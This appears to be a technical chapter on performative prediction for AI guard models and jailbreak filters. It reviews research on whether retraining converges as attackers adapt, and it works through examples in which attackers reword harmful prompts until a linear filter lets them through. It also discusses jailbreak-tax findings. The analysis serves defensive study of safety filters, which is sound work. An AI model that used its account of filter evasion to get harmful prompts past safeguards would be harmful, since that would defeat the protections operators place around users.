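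Perdomo and colleagues bound how much risk a well-chosen penalty adds when the original loss is convex but not strongly convex and ε is below 1. With α = β√ε/(1−ε), retraining settles on a filter whose performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times √ε/(1−ε), which is 0.1 at ε = 0.01 and 4.5 at ε = 0.8. Regularization therefore adds little risk when people respond weakly, but that is also when the operator needs it least.

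Keeping old data can also steady the retraining loop, as pooling did for a while in the cutoff illustration. According to *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), retraining on datasets saved from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest dataset alone.

### From credit scores to neural guard models

Guard models are usually neural networks, and a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. The loss therefore has at least two lowest points, while a strongly convex loss can have only one. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to how users will react, because users respond to what the filter blocks, not to its weights.

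Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore make the traffic depend on the filter's predictions. The loss now has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, and squared error meets this requirement for any network. Their condition for convergence is

√(Cε) × M/γ < 1

Here γ is the curvature of the loss as the prediction changes, and M is the loss's steepest slope. C is the limit on how many times rarer a filter can make any kind of data point. If no filter can cut the frequency of any kind of prompt by more than half, C is 2. Sensitivity ε now measures the change in traffic relative to the average squared change in predictions.

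Mofakhami and colleagues also have to use a different measure of the change in traffic, the chi-squared divergence. It is the sum, over all kinds of data point, of the squared change in frequency divided by the old frequency. They show that with the earth mover's distance, retraining could alternate between two models forever, however small ε was.

The new measure seriously limits how far the theorem applies to jailbreaks. If a kind of prompt never appeared under the old filter but appears under the new one, the divergence is infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who responds to a block by inventing a wording that nobody had used before. It can cover attackers who switch among known disguises, as long as none of the disguises ever disappears from the traffic.

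The conference version of the theorem guaranteed convergence to a single set of predictions, but Mofakhami and colleagues later corrected it. The corrected version guarantees this only when averaging the predictions of any two available filters gives another available filter, which generally fails for a network of fixed size. For networks that don't meet this requirement and are trained with squared error, the left side of the convergence condition doubles, and retraining only reaches a neighborhood of the stable filter. This neighborhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the ideal predictions.

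Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theory on the same public credit data, using a two-layer network with six hidden units. They modeled the applicants on social media users who reword a post after a moderation system rejects it. The network gives each applicant a risk between 0 and 1−δ, and the lender rejects the applicant with a probability equal to that risk plus δ. Rejected applicants replace their changeable features with those of another random applicant. Under this rule, ε and C are both 1/δ, M is 1−δ and γ is 1, so the left side of the condition for networks becomes 2(1−δ)/δ.

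| δ | Range of rejection probabilities | 2(1−δ)/δ | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% to 100% | 0.22 | yes |
| 0.7 | 70% to 100% | 0.86 | yes |
| 0.4 | 40% to 100% | 3 | no |
| 0.1 | 10% to 100% | 18 | no |

Retraining converged at δ = 0.9 and 0.7, as the theory predicts, and also with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theory doesn't predict whether retraining converges at the two lower values of δ, and Mofakhami and colleagues note that convergence becomes harder as δ falls.

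The second column of the table shows that little of this carries over to guard models. The condition holds only when δ is above two-thirds, so the riskiest and safest applicants must differ by less than 33 percentage points in their chance of rejection. A useful guard model blocks nearly all harmful prompts and almost no harmless ones, so its gap should be close to 100 points. It may still converge, as the logistic regression simulation did far outside the condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The simulated applicants are also easier to handle than jailbreakers, because they pick new features at random instead of looking for ones that will pass.

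The experiment suggests what a good stable filter might look like. The network is repeatedly trained on the same fixed features, such as monthly income, with the same label but with randomly drawn values for the features that people can change. Mofakhami and colleagues expect the network to learn to rely less on those changeable features. A guard model trained on many wordings of the same harmful request might similarly learn to rely on what the user is asking for, but only if the operator labeled the reworded versions correctly.

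Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic describe other work on neural networks with a weaker goal, which is to find a filter whose average loss has a slope near zero on its own traffic. This is necessary for stability but not sufficient. If the operator deploys the filter after every small training step, the slope shrinks over time but may level off at a value that depends on ε. Training for longer between deployments lowers that value. In their simpler example of estimating an average, deploying after every step works better when the response is weak, and waiting works better when it is strong. Against jailbreakers, however, waiting also lets any successful disguise keep working until the next version is deployed, which these results don't account for.

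## A rule with a hard cutoff that never settles

In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining never settles. A model predicts an outcome with a number θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a version in which the outcome is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise.

If the first model predicts 0, the outcome is 1. Retraining on that outcome gives θ = 1, which makes the outcome 0, so the next model predicts 0 again. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each of these models has a loss of 1, the highest possible. A stable model would have to predict the outcome it causes, but no model does, because every θ up to ½ causes a 1 and every θ above ½ causes a 0.

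Suppose a guard model blocks prompts written in a certain style when θ, its estimate of the share of them that are harmful, is above ½. While the model allows the style, attackers use it so heavily that nearly every prompt in it is harmful. Once the model blocks the style, the attackers move elsewhere and only harmless users still write that way. The data logged under either decision therefore supports the opposite one.

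Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, since publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him with fixed-point theorems from topology. An accurate forecast is a point where the graph of the outcome against the prediction meets the diagonal. A continuous curve that stays between 0 and 1 must meet the diagonal, but a curve with a jump can skip over it.

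A penalty on large θ, which helped in the credit example, helps little here. If the operator adds δθ² to the loss, the best fit to an outcome z becomes z/(1+δ). With δ = 0.5, the model alternates between 0 and ⅔. With δ = 3, it settles at ¼, but the outcome is then always 1, so the filter permanently allows a style in which every prompt is harmful. Hardt proves that such a penalty can make retraining settle however strong the feedback is, but only when the best prediction depends linearly on the deployed one.

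### Where the jumps come from

Farina and Perdomo point to medicine and education, where people often act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, patients at 19% and 21% may fare very differently, although their predicted risks are nearly the same.

A guard model also turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. If the scores are well spread out, a small change in the cutoff reverses the decision on only a few prompts, so the traffic as a whole doesn't change abruptly. It can change abruptly only if many prompts have nearly the same score, as might happen when thousands of people copy one published jailbreak. A tiny change in the cutoff could then block all of those prompts at once and send their authors looking for a new wording.

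A cutoff can also cause trouble through the loss. Squared error forms a smooth bowl as the prediction changes, but a count of wrong decisions does not. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that when the loss counts mistakes, there may be no stable point, even if the traffic has a finite sensitivity. This happened in the spam chapter's illustration, where the attackers' scores shifted gradually but the retrained cutoff jumped.

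In the paper's simulation of 100,000 people, retraining settled when everyone responded perfectly to the cutoff. When just 1% of people never responded, it swung between two cutoffs. One was the best choice for a population in which nobody responds, and the other was stricter.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Kenya as a reason to doubt such precise responses. In the experiment, an app rewarded participants if it guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the weights in the app's rule tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction. Errors like these would make the jump less sharp.

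### Stable points that exist but are hard to find

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the loss is continuous and convex, and the filter's settings lie in a bounded range. But retraining may never reach it. In their example with a linear loss, 0 is a stable point, but the filter jumps between −1 and 1 unless it starts at 0.

If a filter has one setting and responds continuously, the operator can instead find a stable point easily by deploying a value halfway along the remaining range and retraining once. If retraining gives a higher value, a stable point lies above the deployed one, and if it gives a lower value, a stable point lies below. Ten such trials narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. With many settings, knowing whether each value rose or fell no longer shows which part of the range contains a stable point.

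*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", is a class of search problems in which an answer always exists but may be hard to find. The standard picture is a huge maze of one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts in a room with no way in must eventually reach a room with no way out, because the maze is finite and the path can never return to a room it has passed. But a maze whose rooms have 100-digit binary labels can have 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, and nobody knows a method that always finds the end much faster than walking there. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and the best known is finding a Nash equilibrium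 in a general game.

The hard cases look harmless. Their loss is the one in the example by Miller and colleagues where retraining settled on the worst model, except that θ is now a list of numbers. For this loss the best fit to data at z is θ = z. If deploying θ puts the data at g(θ), retraining replaces θ with g(θ), and a stable point is any θ that g leaves unchanged. Now take a hard problem of the same form, which asks for a point that some other function T leaves unchanged, and set

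g(θ) = (1−λ)θ + λT(θ)

This g leaves the same points unchanged as T. When λ is small, g(θ) is close to θ, so the sensitivity, and with it ρ, is barely above 1. However, the answer then has to be more precise by a factor of 1/λ.

The problem stays PPAD-complete even with a quadratic loss and traffic that shifts linearly with the filter. With a tolerance of 0.001, some problems are hard even when ρ is no higher than 1.07. A fast algorithm exists when ρ exceeds 1 by far less than the tolerance, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt. The paper also shows that any method that explores only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

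These are worst-case results. Retraining may still work on a particular filter's traffic, and the credit scorer settled at a ρ of at least 37. But nobody should expect an algorithm to reliably find a stable filter for every kind of strong response.

When ρ is above 1, there can also be several stable filters. Suppose reviewers tend to treat a block as evidence of harm, so that if one version blocks a share θ of borderline prompts, the next blocks 3θ² − 2θ³. A filter that starts by blocking 40% goes on to block 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 3% and eventually none, whereas one that starts at 60% goes on to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and eventually all. Both end points are stable, and the share blocked by the first version determines which one the filter reaches.

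Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, simulate a company whose past hiring affects who applies. If one group makes up less than 30% of hires, fewer of its members apply in the next round, and if it makes up more, more of them apply, up to half of all applicants. Dong and Ratliff ran the simulation from a start that favored the group and from one that disfavored it. After 300 rounds both classifiers had learned to ignore group membership, but few members of the group were still applying in the run that began by disfavoring them. Similarly, an overly strict first version of a guard model could drive away harmless users who don't return after the operator corrects it, and comparing the final filters would not reveal that loss.

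### Mixing past versions

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles, the lack of stable points and the difficulty of finding them, by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the traffic the mixture causes. The operator can build such a mixture from the successive versions of one filter if the training method is a no-regret algorithm.

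Regret compares the versions that the operator actually deployed with the best single version in hindsight. If θ_t is the version in round t and z_t the data it causes, then after T rounds

Regret_T = sum of loss(z_t, θ_t) − lowest possible sum of loss(z_t, θ) for one fixed θ

A method has no regret if Regret_T/T shrinks toward zero whatever data arrives. Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns the mixture that gives each of the T versions an equal chance. On average over the data drawn, the mixture's loss on the traffic it causes is at most

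lowest loss of any single model on that same traffic + Regret_T/T

The proof is short. The mixture's average loss is the average of the T versions' expected losses, each on its own traffic. The operator sees only one sample from each version's traffic, but it chooses each version before seeing that sample, so the sampling errors average out to zero. This leaves the average difference between the versions' losses and a fixed model's losses on the observed data, which is the regret divided by T.

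The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond, because no-regret methods work even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. Such an opponent could do anything that real users and attackers can.

How fast the mixture approaches stability depends on the loss. The table shows how the remaining error shrinks with the number of rounds T, both for the mixture and for the search for a single stable model.

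| Situation | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved loss, ρ below 1 | 1/T | 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Well-behaved loss, ρ above 1 by a fixed margin | PPAD-complete | 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Any convex loss, any response | may not exist | 1/√T |
| Squared or logistic loss, any response | may not exist | 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor |

Ordinary retraining on the latest traffic is not a no-regret method, but retraining on all past data is one if the loss is strongly convex. The error after T deployments is then at most a constant times (log T + 1)/T. With the linear loss from before, retraining on all past data doesn't help, and a filter that starts at 0.5 still jumps to −1, then to 1, then back. Gradient descent, which adjusts the filter by a small step after each round, works for such losses, but slowly. Its error is guaranteed to be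 at most 1.5/√T times the product of the loss's steepest slope and the width of the range of settings. Bringing that multiple down to 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, or more than 60 years at one a day.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments. They observe that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their algorithm deploys a model from the middle of the range of candidates and measures the slope of its loss on the resulting traffic. It uses the slope to discard part of the range, then deploys a model from the middle of what is left. After the last deployment, it calculates how often to use each model.

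For a filter with d adjustable settings, the method takes roughly d × log(1/tolerance) deployments, and Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when the tolerance is small. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a filter with ten settings and a tolerance of 0.001 needs on the order of 70 deployments. A guard model with 0.6 billion parameters would need billions of deployments, so the method could at most tune a few cutoffs on top of a fixed network.

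If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is well-behaved, the operator can also replace this mixture with a single stable model whose settings are the average of the mixture's. In the one-number loop that alternated between blocking 10% and 30% of borderline prompts, for instance, the average, 20%, is the stable value.

Two limits matter for guard models. First, these algorithms need a loss that is convex in the model's weights, and a neural network's loss is not. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss where, for any mixture of models, some single model beats it by at least ¼. Second, the definition of a stable mixture assumes that people respond to the model drawn, but a jailbreaker can respond to the whole mixture by retrying. If the system picks one of ten versions at random for each prompt, and only one version lets a certain harmful prompt through, an attacker who submits that prompt ten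 times has a 65% chance of success.

### Attackers with a memory

So far the traffic has depended only on the current filter. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which it also depends on earlier filters. In that version, a filter and its traffic are stable as a pair when the traffic stays the same while the filter remains in place, meaning that users have finished adapting, and the filter is the best fit to that traffic.

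In a simple model of memory, a fraction α of the traffic adapts to the current filter in each round while the rest stays as it was. In the alternating example, this makes the swings smaller but doesn't end them. With α = 0.1, the estimated share of harmful prompts ends up alternating between about 47% and 53%, instead of between 0 and 100%. The estimate still crosses ½ in every round, so each version of the filter reverses the previous version's decision.

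Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to traffic that depends in any way on the whole history of filters. With a no-regret method, the average loss over all rounds approaches that of the best single filter on the traffic that actually appeared. This guarantee holds even if attackers accumulate tricks, which should reassure operators who worry about that. But a different filter would have produced a different history. If a strict filter would have discouraged attackers from the start, the comparison leaves out that benefit, because it evaluates the strict filter on the traffic that appeared under the filters actually used.

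*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies traffic that also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, which may make both the stable and the optimal filter drift. Hardt finds that in his linear model, retraining still erases the influence of the starting filter if the feedback stays weak enough in every round. Two operators who began with different filters would end up with the same one, although that filter might keep changing. If the outside changes repeat in a regular cycle, the filters do too.

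### The alternating example with all past data

The alternating example has a strongly convex loss, so retraining on all past data should lead to a stable mixture. For squared error, the best fit is the average of the outcomes so far.

| Version | Prediction θ | Outcome it causes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
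| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 0.36 |

Every second version returns to ½, and the versions in between move closer to it, through 4/7 and 5/9. The loss falls from 1 to about ¼, the same loss a model that always answered ½ would have had from the start. No model does better in this example, because any θ up to ½ causes a 1 and misses it by at least ½, and any higher θ causes a 0 and misses it by more than ½. Farina and Perdomo point out that the mixture is therefore close to performatively optimal as well as stable.

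It would still make a poor filter. If the filter blocks the style whenever θ is above ½, it allows the style in version 3, blocks it in version 4 and allows it again in version 5. Each decision is wrong for all the prompts that follow. An operator who considered missed harmful prompts worse than blocked harmless ones would do better to block the style permanently, even though θ = 1 gives the largest possible squared error.

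A stable mixture can perform badly even on the loss that defines its stability, so the choice of loss is not always to blame. Perdomo (2025) gives an example in which the outcome almost follows the prediction. If the model predicts a probability p of at most 0.5, the outcome is 1 with probability p + 0.01, and if p is higher, with probability p − 0.01. Again no single prediction is stable. Mixing 0.5 equally with a value just above it gives an almost stable mixture, but its average squared error is about 0.25. Always predicting 0, or always predicting 1, has an error of only 0.01 because the outcome then nearly always matches the prediction.

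Suppose an operator starts with a prediction of 0 and keeps retraining on the latest data. The outcome equals 1 in 1% of cases at first, so the next version predicts 0.01, the one after that 0.02, and so on. Each retraining corrects a real error of one percentage point. After 50 of them, the prediction reaches 0.50 and begins to alternate between 0.50 and 0.51, and the loss is 25 times what it was at the start.

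## A linear jailbreak filter trained on prompts that evade it

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies the theory to jailbreaks. In its model, an operator repeatedly retrains a linear filter on the prompts that attackers write in response to it. Zhu and Han prove that this retraining converges under certain conditions, and it converges in their simulation. However, their formula for the attackers moves harmful prompts away from the filter's boundary instead of toward it. If the sign in that formula is reversed, the same loop can reach a point where no linear filter separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

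### A filter with a limit on its errors

The filter judges a prompt by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhu and Han envision it as the first layer of a larger system, where it must judge every prompt quickly and use little compute. It multiplies each number in the embedding ξ by a corresponding weight in w and adds up the results. The filter allows the prompt if this score, written ⟨w,ξ⟩, is positive and blocks it if it is negative.

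Each prompt also has a label y, which is +1 if the prompt is harmless and −1 if it is harmful, so y⟨w,ξ⟩ is positive whenever the filter is right. Zhu and Han ask for a safety margin as well. They want y⟨w,ξ⟩ to be at least 1, so a harmful prompt that scores −0.5 falls short even though the filter blocks it. At most a share ε of the traffic may fall short:

probability that y⟨w,ξ⟩ ≥ 1 must be at least 1 − ε

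This is a chance constraint, meaning it must hold with a given probability. Among the filters that meet it, the operator picks the one with the smallest weights by minimizing ½|w|². The score reaches 1 at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. Apart from the tolerance ε, the filter is a support vector machine.

A single ε covers both kinds of error, which is awkward for a guard model. If 1% of prompts are harmful and ε is 5%, a filter could let every harmful prompt through and still meet the limit. The operator would have to set ε well below the share of harmful prompts, or set separate limits for harmful and harmless prompts.

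### Existence, convergence and growing samples

Zhu and Han call a performatively stable filter a performative solution and use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that one exists. The theorem extends the earlier argument about a continuous curve meeting the diagonal to many dimensions and to rules that return a set of answers, as retraining does when several filters tie for best. The proof requires the candidate filters to form a bounded, convex set that includes its own edges. Retraining any of them must return a nonempty convex set of filters, and these must not jump as the starting filter changes. Against jailbreakers, the most doubtful condition is that retraining always returns a filter. If attackers can make harmful prompts look just like harmless ones, there may be no filter that meets the error limit.

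Zhu and Han's convergence argument requires a number K below 1 such that retraining any two filters multiplies the distance between them by at most K. The contraction argument from the credit example, with K in place of ρ, then gives a single stable filter to which retraining converges.

An operator has only a sample of the traffic. Zhu and Han therefore use the scenario approach, which replaces the chance constraint with a demand that the filter classify every one of N sampled prompts with the full margin. If sampling moves the retrained filter by at most η, then

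next distance from the stable filter ≤ K × current distance + η

With K = 0.8 and η fixed at 0.1, the filter could remain 0.5 away from the stable point forever. The filter converges exactly only if η shrinks, so the sample must grow over time. Zhu and Han find that the sample size can grow as slowly as d + ln t, where d is the number of weights and t is the round. Large sampling errors then become rare fast enough that only finitely many occur, and the factor K shrinks their effects over later rounds.

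A standard bound in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) gives an idea of the numbers. To keep the error rate at or below ε with probability 1 − β, it is enough to have

N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

For example, if ε = 5%, the embedding has 768 numbers and the permitted chance of failure in round t is 1/t², the operator needs about 30,900 prompts in round 10 and 31,300 in round 1,000. Perdomo and colleagues need far larger samples because their proof requires the sample to resemble the whole traffic. Zhu and Han need only the fitted filter to be close to the exact one.

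But they assume this closeness, which conflicts with how they use the sample. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* explains that a solution that has to satisfy a very large number of samples ends up with an error rate near zero, not near ε, so it is stricter than the chance constraint requires.

Suppose the filter has one weight, and harmful prompts lie at distances spread evenly from 1 to 3 from the boundary. With a 5% tolerance, the filter may ignore prompts closer than 1.1, so the target weight is 1/1.1, or 0.91. In a sample of 19 prompts, the closest lies at 1.1 on average, and the fitted weight is about right. In a sample of 999, the closest lies at 1.002 on average, and the fitted weight is close to 1, so more data moves the filter further from its target. Retraining may still converge, but to the filter that tolerates no errors. Allowing the filter to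 fail on a share ε of the sampled prompts would avoid this but make the fitting problem harder to solve.

Requiring the filter to match every label in a sample is also fragile when some labels are wrong. If reviewers mislabel one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If even one harmful prompt is labeled harmless, there may be no filter that matches every label.

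Zhu and Han also describe the loop as a game. They treat the attackers as one population with the same aims, which shifts the mix of prompts away from a baseline. It gains when the filter treats its prompts more favorably, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. The performative solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria of this game, not Stackelberg solutions, since the operator takes the present traffic as given. In this general version, attackers can only change how common each kind of prompt is and cannot invent a wording that the baseline lacks. The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues for neural networks has a similar limitation. The jailbreak example, however, lets attackers change the prompts themselves.

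### A simulation that settles

In the simulation, Zhu and Han train the linear filter on text embeddings and let attackers respond to each version. The first version blocks openly harmful prompts. The attackers then change their prompts, which shifts the cluster of harmful prompts, and retraining moves the filter's boundary to match. The weights soon approach a fixed point.

Zhu and Han present these results as plots. They don't give the filter's error rates or the values of ε and the constants in the attackers' cost. They also don't compare the final filter with one that the operator never retrained. They don't calculate K for the jailbreak example or check that it is below 1.

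The run offers some indirect evidence about K. The ratios of successive changes in the weights would give a lower bound on K, and one would expect the run to settle if K is below 1. However, the credit scorer also settled while far from satisfying its theorem's condition, and a single run tests only one starting filter against one kind of attacker.

### Which way the attackers move

An attacker in the model starts with a harmful prompt at ξ₀ and moves it to the ξ that maximizes

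y⟨w,ξ⟩ − cost of the distance from ξ₀ to ξ

A harmful prompt has y = −1, so this attacker maximizes −⟨w,ξ⟩, which makes the score as low as possible. The filter blocks prompts with low scores, so the attacker moves the prompt deeper into the blocked side, for example from −2 to −2.5.

The solution that Zhu and Han derive has the same property. The attacker's best response is ξ = ξ₀ + yα(|w|)w, where α sets the strength of the response, and the margin becomes

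y⟨w,ξ⟩ = y⟨w,ξ₀⟩ + α(|w|) × |w|²

The last term is always positive, so every response makes the prompt easier to classify correctly. This fits a harmless user (y = +1) who rewords a prompt to raise its score, but not the attackers Zhu and Han describe, who recast harmful requests as hypothetical or academic questions to get past the filter. For these attackers, the last term should be negative.

This is the formula as printed. The simulation code may use the opposite sign, and the written description of the plots doesn't show whether it does.

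Measurements inside language models support the idea that prompts evade a filter by moving toward the side it allows. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) compares the internal representations of harmful prompts before and after an attack. Successful attacks generally moved them closer to those of harmless prompts than failed attacks did, although one model, gemma-7b, did not fit the pattern. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that successful jailbreaks lowered a measure of harmfulness in most models. The size of the drop was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked, so making a prompt look harmless is probably not the only way past a model's training. Both studies examined the model under attack. The direction is less in doubt for a separate filter, because a prompt has to reach the allowed side to pass.

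The printed response function has a smaller inconsistency. Zhu and Han describe α as increasing but bounded, yet their example, α = 1/(λ + κ|w|), falls as the weights grow. The distance moved, |w|/(λ + κ|w|), does increase, but it never exceeds 1/κ. This bound matters a good deal once the sign changes.

### The loop with one weight

A one-dimensional version of the model, not taken from Zhu and Han, illustrates the effect of the sign. Harmful prompts start at −m and harmless ones at +m. The filter has one positive weight w and allows no errors. Attackers move their prompts by r × w, so r measures how strongly they respond to the filter.

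With the printed sign, harmful prompts move out to −(m + rw), and harmless ones move out equally far on the other side. The smallest weight that gives them all a margin of 1 is

next w = 1/(m + rw)

With evasion, harmful prompts move inward to −(m − rw) while harmless ones stay put. The next weight is then

next w = 1/(m − rw)

as long as rw is less than m. If rw reaches m, the harmful prompts are at or past the boundary, and no positive weight can block them. A negative weight would block the harmless prompts instead.

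The table takes m = 2 and a starting weight of 0.5.

| Attackers' response | r | Weight in successive versions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.2 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.41, 0.40 … | settles at 0.40 |
| Evasion | 0.5 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.58, 0.585 … | settles at 0.586 |
| Evasion | 1.2 | 0.50, 0.71, 0.88, 1.05, 1.36, 2.69 | no separating filter |
| Evasion, moving at most 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.50, 0.71, 0.88, 1.05, 1.36, 2.00, 2.00 … | settles at 2 |

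With the printed sign, retraining converges for every r. A larger weight pushes the harmful prompts further away, so the next round of retraining produces a smaller one. Near the stable weight w*, the feedback strength b is −(1 − mw*), which always lies between −1 and 0. Even at r = 100, b is only −0.82. A simulation with this sign would therefore converge almost regardless of how responsive the attackers were.

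Evasion makes the feedback positive. A larger weight brings the harmful prompts closer to the boundary, and the next filter needs a larger weight again to restore the margin. (The earlier guess that attackers make b negative was about a different number, the share of borderline prompts blocked.) A stable weight has to satisfy w(m − rw) = 1. The left side is the margin that a harmful prompt has after the attacker has moved it. Raising w multiplies the remaining distance but also shortens it, so this margin peaks at m²/(4r), when w = m/(2r). A margin of 1 is possible only if

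m² ≥ 4r

For m = 2, this means r can be at most 1. At r = 1.2 the margin never exceeds 0.83, so retraining has no fixed point to converge to. Kakutani's theorem can help only under the same condition, because a range of weights from 0 to some maximum that retraining never leaves exists only if m² ≥ 4r.

Even below the threshold, the starting point matters. At r = 0.5 there are two stable weights, 0.586 and 3.41. Retraining approaches 0.586 from any start below 3.41, but from 3.5 it goes to 4, where the attackers reach the boundary exactly. Each round shrinks the distance from 0.586 to about 17% of what it was when the weight is nearby, whereas a weight near 3.41 ends each round almost 6 times as far from it. K therefore varies with the filter's weight and is not a fixed property of the attackers.

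At r = 1.2, retraining also makes a working filter fail. Under the first version, attackers move their prompts from −2 to −1.4. This gives a score of −0.7, so the filter blocks all of them and would keep doing so if it were never retrained. But the score falls short of the full margin of 1, so each retraining raises the weight to restore that margin, and attackers respond by moving their prompts further. When the weight reaches 2.69, the harmful prompts land at +1.23 and all get through.

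Two features of the illustration make it more fragile than a real filter. First, the boundary is fixed at zero because the printed model has no adjustable cutoff. If retraining could place the boundary midway between the two groups, the case r = 1.2 would settle at a weight of 0.61, and the loop would fail only for r above 2. Second, the attackers respond to the size of the weight, as Zhu and Han's do. Doubling the weight makes the attackers move twice as far, even though it changes none of the filter's decisions. Someone who only wants a prompt to pass has no reason to move farther when those decisions stay the same.

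### When the disguise has a limit

An attacker can reword a prompt only so far before it stops being a request for what the attacker wants. The last row of the table uses an assumed limit of 1.5 on how far a prompt can move. Harmful prompts then never get closer to the boundary than 0.5, so retraining never needs a weight above 1/0.5, or 2. The weight rises to 2 and stays there. Any limit L smaller than m similarly caps the weight at 1/(m − L), and since a larger weight never leads to a smaller next one, the sequence of weights must converge. If L is larger than m, convergence is not guaranteed, because prompts can cross the boundary and still request what the attacker wants.

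Zhu and Han's own response function has such a limit, a ceiling of 1/κ. When the function's sign is reversed and its constants give the same initial response of 1.2 and maximum of 1.5, retraining settles at a weight of 0.68. This is much lower than 2 because the response weakens gradually, long before it reaches the ceiling.

*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that some learning rules can fail to converge even when movement is limited. People in its model care only about acceptance and will move at most a distance α to get it. The learner uses the Perceptron algorithm, which changes its weights only after a mistake. It adds the features of a wrongly rejected case to the weights and subtracts those of a wrongly accepted one.

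One of their examples can be adapted to prompts. Harmful prompts start at −1 and 0.5, a harmless one starts at 1, and α is 0.5. The filter begins with a cutoff at 1, so the harmful prompt at 0.5 moves to 1 and passes. Correcting this mistake makes the filter block everything, including the harmless prompt. Correcting that second mistake returns the cutoff to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. A cutoff of 1.25 would make no mistakes, because the harmless user could reach it by rewording and the attacker could not.

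If the learner knows α, Ahmadi and colleagues can repair the algorithm. In the basic version the true boundary passes through zero. The repaired algorithm raises its cutoff to α, so anyone who moves will stop exactly at the cutoff. When it finds a harmful case there, it subtracts α from the position before learning from it. This may overcorrect, since the case may have moved less than α, but an overcorrected case still lies on the harmful side of the true boundary. Each mistake therefore turns the weights toward a correct filter by at least a fixed amount, while their length can grow only slowly. The number of mistakes is at most

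(R + α)²/γ²

R is the largest distance from zero to any original case, and γ is the distance from the true boundary to the nearest case. With R = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 225 mistakes, compared with 100 if nobody moved.

Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version that learns α as it runs. People may differ in how far they will move, but by no more than γ/2, which is a narrow range for a population that includes both casual users and automated attacks. A later variant, *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), relies on the fact that people in such a model change their features only when the change will get them accepted. Any case that the classifier rejects is therefore in its original form, and the learner can trust its features. This does not hold for jailbreakers, whose blocked prompts include many failed disguises because trying one takes almost no effort.

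### Evidence for a limit

To show that the limit exists, researchers would have to rewrite harmful prompts to score better and better on a given filter, and measure how useful the answers are. If there is a limit that helps the filter, usefulness should collapse before the prompts reach the allowed side. The test would have to include the best available attack, because an average over many attacks can hide one that loses no usefulness.

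Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, worked out how to measure usefulness without judging dangerous answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak)/original accuracy

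Some jailbreak methods that heavily rewrote the request reduced accuracy by up to 92%, while one that surrounded the request with examples reduced it very little. The methods were similarly successful at getting past refusals, so a method's success at this isn't enough to tell whether a prompt has kept its purpose. These attacks targeted the models' own refusals, not a separate filter.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. Stronger models are better at understanding requests that are disguised in complicated ways. The limit therefore depends on the main model as well as the prompt, and an operator who upgrades that model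 may loosen the limit without changing the filter.

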